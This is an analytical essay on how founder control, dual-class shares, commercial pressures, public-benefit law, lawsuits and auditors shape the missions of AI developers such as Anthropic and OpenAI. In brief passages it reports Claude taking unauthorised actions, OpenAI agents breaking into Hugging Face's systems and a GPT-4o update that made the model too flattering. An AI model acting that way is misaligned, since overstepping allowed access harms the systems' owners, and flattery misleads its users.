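Investors accept unequal votes most readily from sought-after companies, which can bias comparisons. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues studied companies that changed their voting rules after listing. Their data cover 1,151 American companies that had unequal votes at some time between 1971 and 2022. They compared 186 companies that adopted unequal votes with companies that kept a single class of shares. Tobin's q rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group in the year of the change, but the gain had essentially vanished after ten years. Citations of the adopting companies' patents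 rose and stayed higher.

Kim and colleagues explain this with a model in which a founder who cannot be dismissed works harder on things that are valuable only inside the company, but takes more for themselves as the years pass. Companies choose when to change their rules, however, so another plan adopted at the same time could have caused part of the gain. Still, in both studies, extra votes help shareholders most in the early years. Meta has been public since 2012 and Google since 2004, so both are well past that period. SpaceX has only just listed, but Musk founded it in 2002, and it is not obvious whether the listing date or the founding date matters more.

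Adams and Ferreira still regard the evidence on company value as inconclusive. They also question whether extra votes keep chief executives in their jobs. Aran, Broughman and Pollman matched each of 79 venture-backed companies with unequal votes to two single-class companies. Chief executives resigned or were replaced at nearly the same rate in both groups, 7.0 and 7.6 percent a year, though a founder who steps down as chief executive can keep the votes. The main difference was that buyers acquired 16 percent of the companies with unequal votes and 32 percent of the others.

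The difference in acquisitions matters for missions because Hart and Zingales expect takeovers to be one way a careful company drifts from its mission. Extra votes appear to make takeovers less likely. But none of these studies measured whether a company kept a promise to the public.

Patents are the closest substitute for a measure of how founder control affects a company's mission, but a poor one, because more innovation at an AI developer could mean better safety methods or dangerous models sooner. Kim and colleagues suggest that unequal votes suit founders with "altruistic preferences", whose private satisfaction costs shareholders relatively little, but they did not test this prediction of their model. The evidence on missions is still a handful of cases like Musk's and Sutskever's, with no comparison group.

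### Do founders let their special votes lapse?

Some charters contain a sunset clause, which turns special shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event. Without one, the controller normally has to agree to the change, and few do. Cremers and colleagues found that about 18 percent of the companies they studied moved to equal votes within nine years of listing. The yearly rate peaked between the fourth and sixth years and then fell, so founders became less willing to give up control as the advantage to shareholders was running out.

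Founders seem especially reluctant to give up their special votes. Field and Lowry studied American listings from 1988 to 2017, including companies that a corporate parent had spun off while keeping the special votes. Among companies still trading after five years, 51 percent of the spin-offs had equalised their votes, against 9 percent of the rest. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies were substantially less likely to accept a sunset clause tied to a date or a minimum shareholding.

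Even a clause with a fixed date may not hold. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, originally had a clause that would end its founder's special votes once the special shares fell below a tenth of all shares. In 2020 its stockholders replaced this with a final date of 22 December 2025. The change needed two-thirds of all voting power and, as The Trade Desk (2020) announced, a majority of the ordinary Class A holders' votes.

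Three months before The Trade Desk's founder-control structure was due to expire, the company asked to extend it to December 2035 (Boardroom Alpha's *Trade Desk Inc*), and Simply Wall St reports that stockholders approved. Manifest quotes the company as arguing that the structure had protected its "ability to invest boldly", an argument a founder can make in any year.

*Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2023) describes two other ways founders have tried to prolong their control. Alphabet issued shares without votes, so its founders could sell stock without losing their majority. Facebook, now Meta, proposed something similar but withdrew it in 2017 to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Zuckerberg had wanted to give away most of his shares and keep control, much as Anthropic's founders now can through their Class F share. Some companies, including the review site Yelp, let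 the extra votes lapse on schedule. Berger and colleagues think that extensions are sometimes justified and that charters should set the conditions for them in advance. Berger's law firm represented both Alphabet and The Trade Desk's founder, so he is not a neutral observer.

### Expiry by date, by departure or by shareholding

If special votes end on a fixed date, nobody needs to judge whether the founder has become a liability. The CII wants them to end within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. That is roughly the age at which Cremers and colleagues found a discount. But a fixed date can also remove protection at a bad moment. An AI developer that listed in 2026 could lose it in 2033 while deciding what to do with a dangerous model.

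Kim and colleagues warn that a founder who expects to lose control will put less into the company. When companies abolished special votes, those without a sunset clause lost value at first, while those with one saw no discernible change. Kim and colleagues infer that founders with such a clause were already less motivated. Another possible explanation is that investors had known about the clause for years and had already allowed for it in the share price.

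A sunset clause that ends a founder's special votes on death, incapacity or departure keeps those votes with the person whose judgement justified them. It would stop heirs from inheriting control of an AI developer, but it does nothing about a healthy founder who makes bad decisions and refuses to leave. *Riding off into the Sunset*, a study of recent American listings, finds that companies with such clauses later outperformed both single-class companies and those whose special votes had no sunset clause. It also finds that sunset clauses made executives less willing to take risks and that the quality of innovation fell. Shareholders may regret these effects, but some reluctance to take risks could be useful at an AI developer.

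Requiring founders to hold a minimum stake to keep their votes ensures that they bear a reasonable part of any loss. However, founders can avoid triggering the rule by not selling, and it penalises those who give their shares to charity. If Anthropic's founders had to keep a tenth of the company between them to retain their votes, they could not fulfil their charitable pledges without losing control.

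The expiry of founder control normally passes it to the ordinary shareholders, whatever the trigger. At Meta or SpaceX, they could then replace a founder who wasted money, but they would have no more reason than the founder to delay a profitable model, and perhaps less. Anthropic's trust would still elect most of the board after the founders' share lapsed. A founder without such a trust who wanted the mission to outlast them would have to name the recipient of the votes in the charter while still holding enough votes to get that approved.

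## How do customers, suppliers and lenders influence the controllers?

A founder with most of the votes cannot lose a board election, and neither can a nonprofit board that chooses its own members. But both need money for computers and staff, so customers, suppliers and lenders can make one decision more expensive than another without casting a vote. A customer can leave, a supplier can hold back chips, and a lender can refuse the next loan.

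### Advertising and subscriptions

A developer that sells advertising earns more when people use its product for longer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence the answers. Even if it keeps that promise, it now has a reason to prefer a chatbot that people find hard to stop using. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could probably treat that as a safety question. But the harm would build up over millions of ordinary conversations, so the committee might never face a release that it clearly ought to stop.

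Subscribers pay a flat fee, so an extra hour of use costs the developer money and earns it nothing. Its revenue depends on whether they renew, so it has a reason to make a product they would miss. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model many people liked for its warmth. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Earlier that year, OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Restoring the model may still have been right, since some people had come to rely on it, but subscribers changed OpenAI's decision much faster than a board usually would.

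### Business customers

Business customers who pay for what they use provided about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. These customers reward models that do useful work reliably and cheaply, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

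Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47 percent in the third, according to the research firm Sacra. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Claude models that customers disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Growth of 47 percent in three months is still fast, but the slowdown shows how soon a competitor's better model can hurt a developer's sales. A controller who holds back a strong model for three months may lose more than three months of sales, because a business that has moved its software to a competitor's model may not come back.

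Business customers can reward caution too. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as blocking other customers from using the model to design a weapon.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

A government that buys AI can also punish a company that refuses its terms. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic kept its restrictions and publicly criticised the government's position. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. This label can cost a company more than the disputed contract, because other defence suppliers may also stop using its products.

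On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic over its designation as a supply chain risk. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism during the contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A separate, narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington at the time (Fortune, 2026, *Judge*).

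The ruling makes this kind of punishment riskier for the government, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from a company whose limits it dislikes. Google accepted use for "any lawful government purpose" and kept its access to that market. Developers still have a financial incentive to drop their restrictions. Anthropic could afford to refuse because its revenue in the first half of the year was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. A developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in long before a court could rule in its favour.

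### Suppliers that also invest

Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the listing. According to Zinner, five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing, directly or through partners. Google paid about $10 billion and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion. The new shares carry no general vote, but suppliers also have contracts that set out when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent.

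A supplier can profit from an investment that would be a poor one for anyone else. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's stock, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost $5 billion to make. If the developer would not otherwise have bought those chips, the chip maker has in effect spent $5 billion to get $10 billion of stock. It profits unless the stock loses more than half its value, whereas an ordinary investor loses money as soon as the price falls. The supplier can therefore tolerate a developer that buys too much computing, and has more to lose than other shareholders if the developer slows down.

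Some financing terms also reward expansion. The chip maker AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and it paid half of that at the listing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after the listing. If Anthropic delayed some of those deliveries, it could have less credit available by the time the facility expires in 2029. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

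One of Anthropic's suppliers is a direct competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built. The investment site inter.capital puts the wider contract with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Musk has no seat on Anthropic's board, but he could remove a great deal of its computing capacity within three months. Ending the contract would cost SpaceX $15 billion a year in revenue, so he would need a strong reason to do it.

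Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing and takes a share of its revenue until 2030. This share grows with sales even when they lose money, so it rewards low prices and fast growth. The payments are capped, reportedly at $38 billion in total, which weakens this incentive. If Microsoft's share were 20 percent, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. A delay would then reduce the payments to Microsoft only if it kept OpenAI's total sales below that figure until the payments ended.

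Lenders have a different interest, because they receive the same repayments however well a company does. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging but had not confirmed as closed. A separate company would borrow the money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Like an investor close to a profit cap, a lender should dislike a reckless gamble more than ordinary shareholders do, but it would also object to a delay long enough to put the lease payments at risk.

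### Shareholders without control

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or replace the trust's directors, so their main power is to sell. A lower share price hurts employees who hold stock and makes it more expensive to raise money or hire people with new shares.

Shareholders reward growth, and the price they paid for Anthropic's shares already reflects a lot of expected growth. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to nearly seven times the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic listed at an even higher valuation, about $1.4 trillion. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese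 models with fewer restrictions, would lead developers to rethink their safeguards.

### Why fixed commitments make delay expensive

Developers have to order computing capacity years before they know what they will earn from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule of commitments from Anthropic's amended prospectus. The monthly averages below are calculated from that schedule.

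| Period | Commitments | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $2.5 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month, slightly less than its average monthly commitments for the next year, before any other expenses. Sales had risen to a rate of about $6.7 billion a month by October, but commitments for the period after that year average $9.8 billion a month, 73 percent above third-quarter revenue. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

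Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total came with conditions or termination rights. However, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. Kahn reports about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue as of June, though the company has been offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year deals with minimum spending.

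Fixed payments for computing make it more expensive for a developer to delay a model out of caution. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion a month. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, so serving the model's customers might take $1 billion of computing a month. If the company paid only for the computing it used, a month's delay would cost it $1 billion, because it would lose $2 billion in sales but save $1 billion on computing. If it had already committed to buying the computing, the delay would cost the full $2 billion.

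Fixed commitments can double the cost of a delay without changing how dangerous the model is. The company could recover part of the loss by using the idle machines for other work, such as safety research.

Anthropic's cash and expected proceeds from share sales would cover about two and a half years of payments on this schedule even if revenue stopped. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

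OpenAI appears to depend more on investors than Anthropic does. Galileo Research (2026), drawing on confidential figures leaked to the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's projected training costs at $121 billion in 2028. Anthropic's were expected to peak at about $30 billion a year. OpenAI did not expect to produce more cash than it used until after 2030, whereas Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

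The leaked projections predate Anthropic's prospectus, so the gap in spending may have narrowed since. But a developer that needs new money every year has to keep investors willing to fund it, and OpenAI's investors have already used that leverage to get the profit caps removed.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving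 more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Before this, Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

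Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

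The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company should know more when it starts the training run. Lifland expects a larger effect from a rule Anthropic is trying out, which has it wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If Anthropic kept to the rule as AI took over more of that research, full automation of the research would come about two weeks later.

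If continued research makes up for most of the lost time, the training delay should also set Anthropic back much less than six weeks. The pause on releases is probably more expensive, because it holds back models that customers would already pay for. At $2 billion a month, as in the earlier example, a six-week pause would cost nearly $3 billion.

Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, adding roughly $100 billion to the company's value. The shares had dipped below the offering price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. We can't tell from one morning's trading why they rose. Investors may have been glad that Anthropic was protecting its most valuable asset from thieves, or they may have taken the announcement as a sign that its models were very powerful, especially since rumours of a breakthrough against encryption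 had spread that weekend.

Commercial pressure evidently allowed a delay of this size, but it may have affected the timing. In September, Karpf had written in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI's risks, but not enough to delay the listing. In October, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

By the time Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had sold its shares and had enough cash to wait. Founders who put money first might have behaved this way, and so might founders who raised the money partly so they could afford to be careful. We would learn more from a year-long delay in which competitors took Anthropic's customers.

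### Does revenue make a developer more independent?

A developer that depends on one source of money has to please that source. DeepMind's only customer was its owner, and in 2023 OpenAI's board faced a single partner that could hire the company's whole staff. Anthropic, by contrast, had more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year by May 2026, according to Galileo Research. If each provided an equal share of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose less than 0.1 percent of that revenue if any one left. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that this independence matters, since the company refused a powerful customer and kept growing.

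In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that commercial success can spread good practice. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that competitors then copy the racing as well as the safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

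Having many small customers protects a developer from the demands of any one of them, but not from a demand that nearly all of them share, such as a more capable model next month. Growth has also made Anthropic more dependent on its suppliers. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of its stock, and it owes them at least $231 billion for computing, whether or not it uses it.

A controller's freedom depends more on the money left after bills than on revenue. A company that earns $6 billion a month and owes $3 billion can afford to hold back a model, while one that earns $60 billion and owes $70 billion cannot do so for long. Computing contracts therefore determine much of the cost of holding back a model years before anyone knows which model will require it. Anthropic did not expect its trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, but trustees who want their directors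 to be able to hold back a model in 2029 have reason to care about the contracts the company signs now.

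## Who can enforce the mission if the controllers do not?

A controlling body can have the legal power and the money to hold back a dangerous model and still let the company release it. Someone else would then have to force the controllers to act. Shareholders, state attorneys general, donors, employees, the public and outside auditors could all try, but most have little power to do so or little reason to try.

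### Shareholders who want more caution

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors owe no duty to the people affected, and only stockholders may sue to enforce this balancing requirement, as Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) explains. Members of the public can still sue a developer on other grounds. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* mentions dozens of pending suits against OpenAI, including consumer protection claims and one over a death. These plaintiffs can seek compensation for an injury but cannot ask a court to rule that the directors neglected the mission.

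Stockholders also need a large enough holding to sue over the balance. The minimum is 2 percent of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent, and stockholders may combine their holdings to reach either figure. (In 2019 the threshold covered only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, according to the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019). It now covers every kind of suit over the balance.)

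| Company | Value | Stock needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unlisted | $1.25 trillion | 2%, about $25 billion |
| Anthropic before its listing | $965 billion | 2%, about $19 billion |
| Anthropic after its listing | $1.4 trillion | $2 million |

Anthropic's listing therefore made it possible for far more people to sue. The threshold is now about one part in 700,000 of the company, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. A thousand people with $2,000 of shares each could meet it together. A charity could also buy enough shares to sue, but in a derivative suit it would need to have owned them before the decision it challenged.

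A thousand OpenAI employees with $11 million of stock each would together hold less than half the stock needed to sue over how directors balance competing interests. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough shares to sue, but it can already replace the directors. Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's directors, but it probably could not bring such a suit because it holds a single share with no claim on profits.

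Most shareholders have little financial reason to sue for more caution. If a fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock won an order that delayed a model and lowered the company's value by 5 percent, the fund would lose $100,000 on top of its legal fees. Shareholders who think the directors have been too cautious can use the same right to sue, and they have more financial reason to.

### A duty or a permission?

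Directors have strong legal protection even against a stockholder who meets the threshold. The law treats them as having done their duty if they were informed and disinterested, unless they made a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith under the rules on damages and legal costs. A stockholder might therefore persuade a court to stop a decision, but would seldom win money from the directors who made it.

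Courts have rarely ruled on these duties, although Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's main company disputes, decided a case about MPower Financing, a student lender. MPower was short of cash in early 2025, and a committee of independent directors accepted financing from two existing lenders. The deal let them raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent.

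Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched the market properly for a better deal. As Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price for stockholders when they sell control. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have this duty, and it dismissed the suit.

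The stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and they complained only about their own financial interests. Nobody argued that the directors had neglected students or MPower's public benefit, so we can't infer from the ruling how a court would treat a board that ignored its mission. The court also left open whether judges should sometimes apply a stricter test and ask if the directors' balancing was reasonable.

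Critics of the PBC form say its mission is unenforceable. Its defenders can reply that the form was meant to free directors to serve a public purpose, whether or not anyone could compel them to. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), written soon after Delaware created the form, said it permits directors to consider social purposes. But the statute also requires directors to balance the three interests. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the law firm that defended OpenAI against Musk writes that directors "can and must" do so.

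The critics describe more accurately how this duty works in practice. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. A disinterested board that actually considers them should survive almost any challenge. A suit would have a better chance if the directors had never seen the relevant evidence. For example, if managers hid a safety team's warning and the board then approved a release, a stockholder could argue that the decision was not informed.

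Even a permission is useful when the controllers want to use it. If Anthropic's delay in November 2026 had cost shareholders $70 billion, its directors could have defended it without claiming that the company would eventually recover the money. But the same law would have protected them if they had not delayed. The PBC form gives directors more freedom, so its effect on the mission depends largely on who chooses those directors.

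### What attorneys general can do

A charity has no shareholders to watch over it, so each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, protects charitable assets on the public's behalf. An attorney general can demand records, sue directors who misuse the assets, ask a court to remove them, and try to block a deal that transfers the assets for less than they are worth. Delaware had this authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it was incorporated there, and California had it because the nonprofit operated there.

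OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 gave both states a strong negotiating position. The nonprofit was giving up its claim to profits above the caps in return for stock, and an attorney general could have asked a court to stop that exchange. OpenAI was also under pressure to finish, because investors had made funding conditional on the change. If a lawsuit had only a one in five chance of blocking a deal, but would delay it for a year and cost the company $30 billion of investment, the company would concede a great deal to avoid the suit, even if it expected to win. The attorneys general could therefore obtain conditions on safety and on control of the board without proving in court that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

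The attorneys general lost most of this leverage when the restructuring closed. To enforce the conditions now, they would have to show that OpenAI had broken one, and some of the most important, such as the rule for safety and security questions, leave a lot of room for interpretation. The foundation must warn California before it agrees to a change of control, which would give the state time to object, but it doesn't have to warn the state before the company releases a risky model. Each office also supervises many other charities and probably has few people who could assess such a model. Voters elect both attorneys general, and their successors may be either less or more interested in OpenAI.

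Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has comparable authority over it. The lawyers who helped design its trust have written that the company, and large enough groups of long-standing stockholders, can sue to enforce the trust's terms. The trustees are supposed to resist the commercial interests of these same parties. Google, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies, with no charitable purpose or balancing duty that anyone could enforce.

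### Musk's attempt as a donor

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit $38 million, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he claimed breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used donated money for something other than its charitable purpose. He also claimed unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

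*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) gives the sum as up to $134 billion and adds that he wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

Musk first had to show that a charitable trust existed. Donors usually lose control of a gift unless they attach conditions to it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the defence argued his donations were not specific enough to create such a trust. A defence lawyer told the jury that there was no evidence of any restriction on his gifts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

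No court has decided whether OpenAI's early promises created a charitable trust, or whether its leaders breached one. Musk's lawsuit raised those questions, but on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim, so it could not rest on harm before 5 August 2021. The American Bazaar gives later cut-off dates for the other two claims. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

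Any donor would face this problem with an organisation that changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. Each later step was small enough to defend as a continuation of the one before. By the time the change looked serious enough to justify a lawsuit, OpenAI could argue that the change had begun too long ago to sue over.

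Musk was also an unusual donor because he could afford years of litigation and owned a competitor that would have gained if the court had broken up OpenAI. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said Musk had held the claims back to use as a weapon against a competitor. This alleged motive gave OpenAI an easy way to discredit the claims, though it would not make them wrong. A donor without a competing business might have been more credible, but few such donors could have paid for the case.

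Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that he would have difficulty because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Even if he won the appeal, the likely result would be further proceedings, since the jury decided nothing about the charitable trust.

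### What outsiders can find out

Musk lost his lawsuit, but it produced a great deal of evidence. It made public Murati's testimony, Brockman's private notes, and Kolter's testimony about the delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested. An attorney general could have demanded much of this evidence without a trial, but would not necessarily have published it.

PBC law requires companies to disclose much less. Directors must send stockholders a statement on the public benefit at least every two years, with facts about the company's progress and an assessment of it. But the board sets the objectives and chooses the measures, and the company need not publish the statement or hire anyone to check it. A developer could aim to publish 50 safety papers a year, publish 60 and report success, even if it had released a model against its safety team's advice. The statute expressly allows a company's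 charter to require public statements and outside certification.

Secrecy weakens each enforcer in a different way. Anthropic has not published its trust agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether the trustees are following it. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular release violated the contract. Donors need to learn of a change early enough to sue, and a published record would also make it harder to dispute when they should have known about it.

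A stock market listing helps somewhat, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. If Anthropic told investors that the trust was free to choose directors while a private agreement dictated its choices, shareholders who lost money might have a claim. They would not need $2 million of stock, because that threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty. But they would have to show a financial loss, and there may be none, since neglecting the mission may raise the share price.

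Employees are often the first to know that something is wrong, but their job gives them no right to sue over the mission. They can resign, organise a petition or speak publicly, as Google's staff did over the Pentagon contract, though they did not stop it. A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, but an employee who sees the board quietly giving up its mission may not have a specific danger to report. At OpenAI, that employee could still take evidence about the foundation to the state officials who supervise it.

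### Would the new auditors examine governance?

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

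The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due the same day, so companies may hire auditors a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

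According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditors' task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That covers safety controls, and an auditor could do the job thoroughly without looking at who controls the company. It could confirm that a monitoring system catches 99 percent of dangerous requests without asking whether the directors who accepted the 1 percent miss rate were independent. It might also find that every control worked as intended even though the company had set its safety standards too low.

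Even so, these audits could help the people who are supposed to enforce the mission. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's directors depend heavily on the companies' own staff for information, and an outside auditor could tell them what managers had missed or played down. A written warning would also make it harder for board members to say later that they had not known. At Meta and SpaceX, where the founder can outvote everyone else, an auditor may be one of the directors' few independent sources of information. But each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to avoid offending the managers.

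An audit of governance would examine different facts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, an auditor could have checked when the safety committee first heard of the earlier warnings. At Anthropic, an auditor could check whether the trustees received the information they asked for, and whether any private agreement limits who they can elect. These questions are easier to answer than whether a company benefits humanity, because the answers are in emails, contracts and minutes. The auditor would need access to those records and permission to publish its findings, but the Accord's commitments include neither.

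## What do mission-controlled companies outside AI show?

An audit of OpenAI or Anthropic could cover only a few years of decisions. Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large companies for much longer, in some cases for more than a century. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had a board to guard its social mission since 2000.

### Companies controlled by foundations

Industrial foundations are nonprofits without owners that control one or more ordinary businesses. They are common in Denmark, where foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Each foundation holds less than a third of its company's shares but around three-quarters of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) also lists the German manufacturer Robert Bosch and India's Tata Group as examples.

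Research by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has mostly found that foundation-owned companies perform no worse than others. In a summary of earlier studies, Thomsen reports that they performed as well as companies owned by investors or families. A 2004 study he wrote with Caspar Rose found no difference in Tobin's q, or in stock returns after allowing for risk. In theory, foundation-owned companies should do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) explains that directors who cannot keep the profits have less reason to monitor managers, and that a company with limited access to the stock market may grow too slowly.

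Results from Germany are slightly less favourable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned companies performed somewhat worse financially than similar family firms and financed themselves more cautiously. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found the same caution in Denmark, where foundation-owned companies carried little debt and replaced their managers less often than other companies. The lower turnover may mean that foundations are patient or that they are slow to dismiss bad managers.

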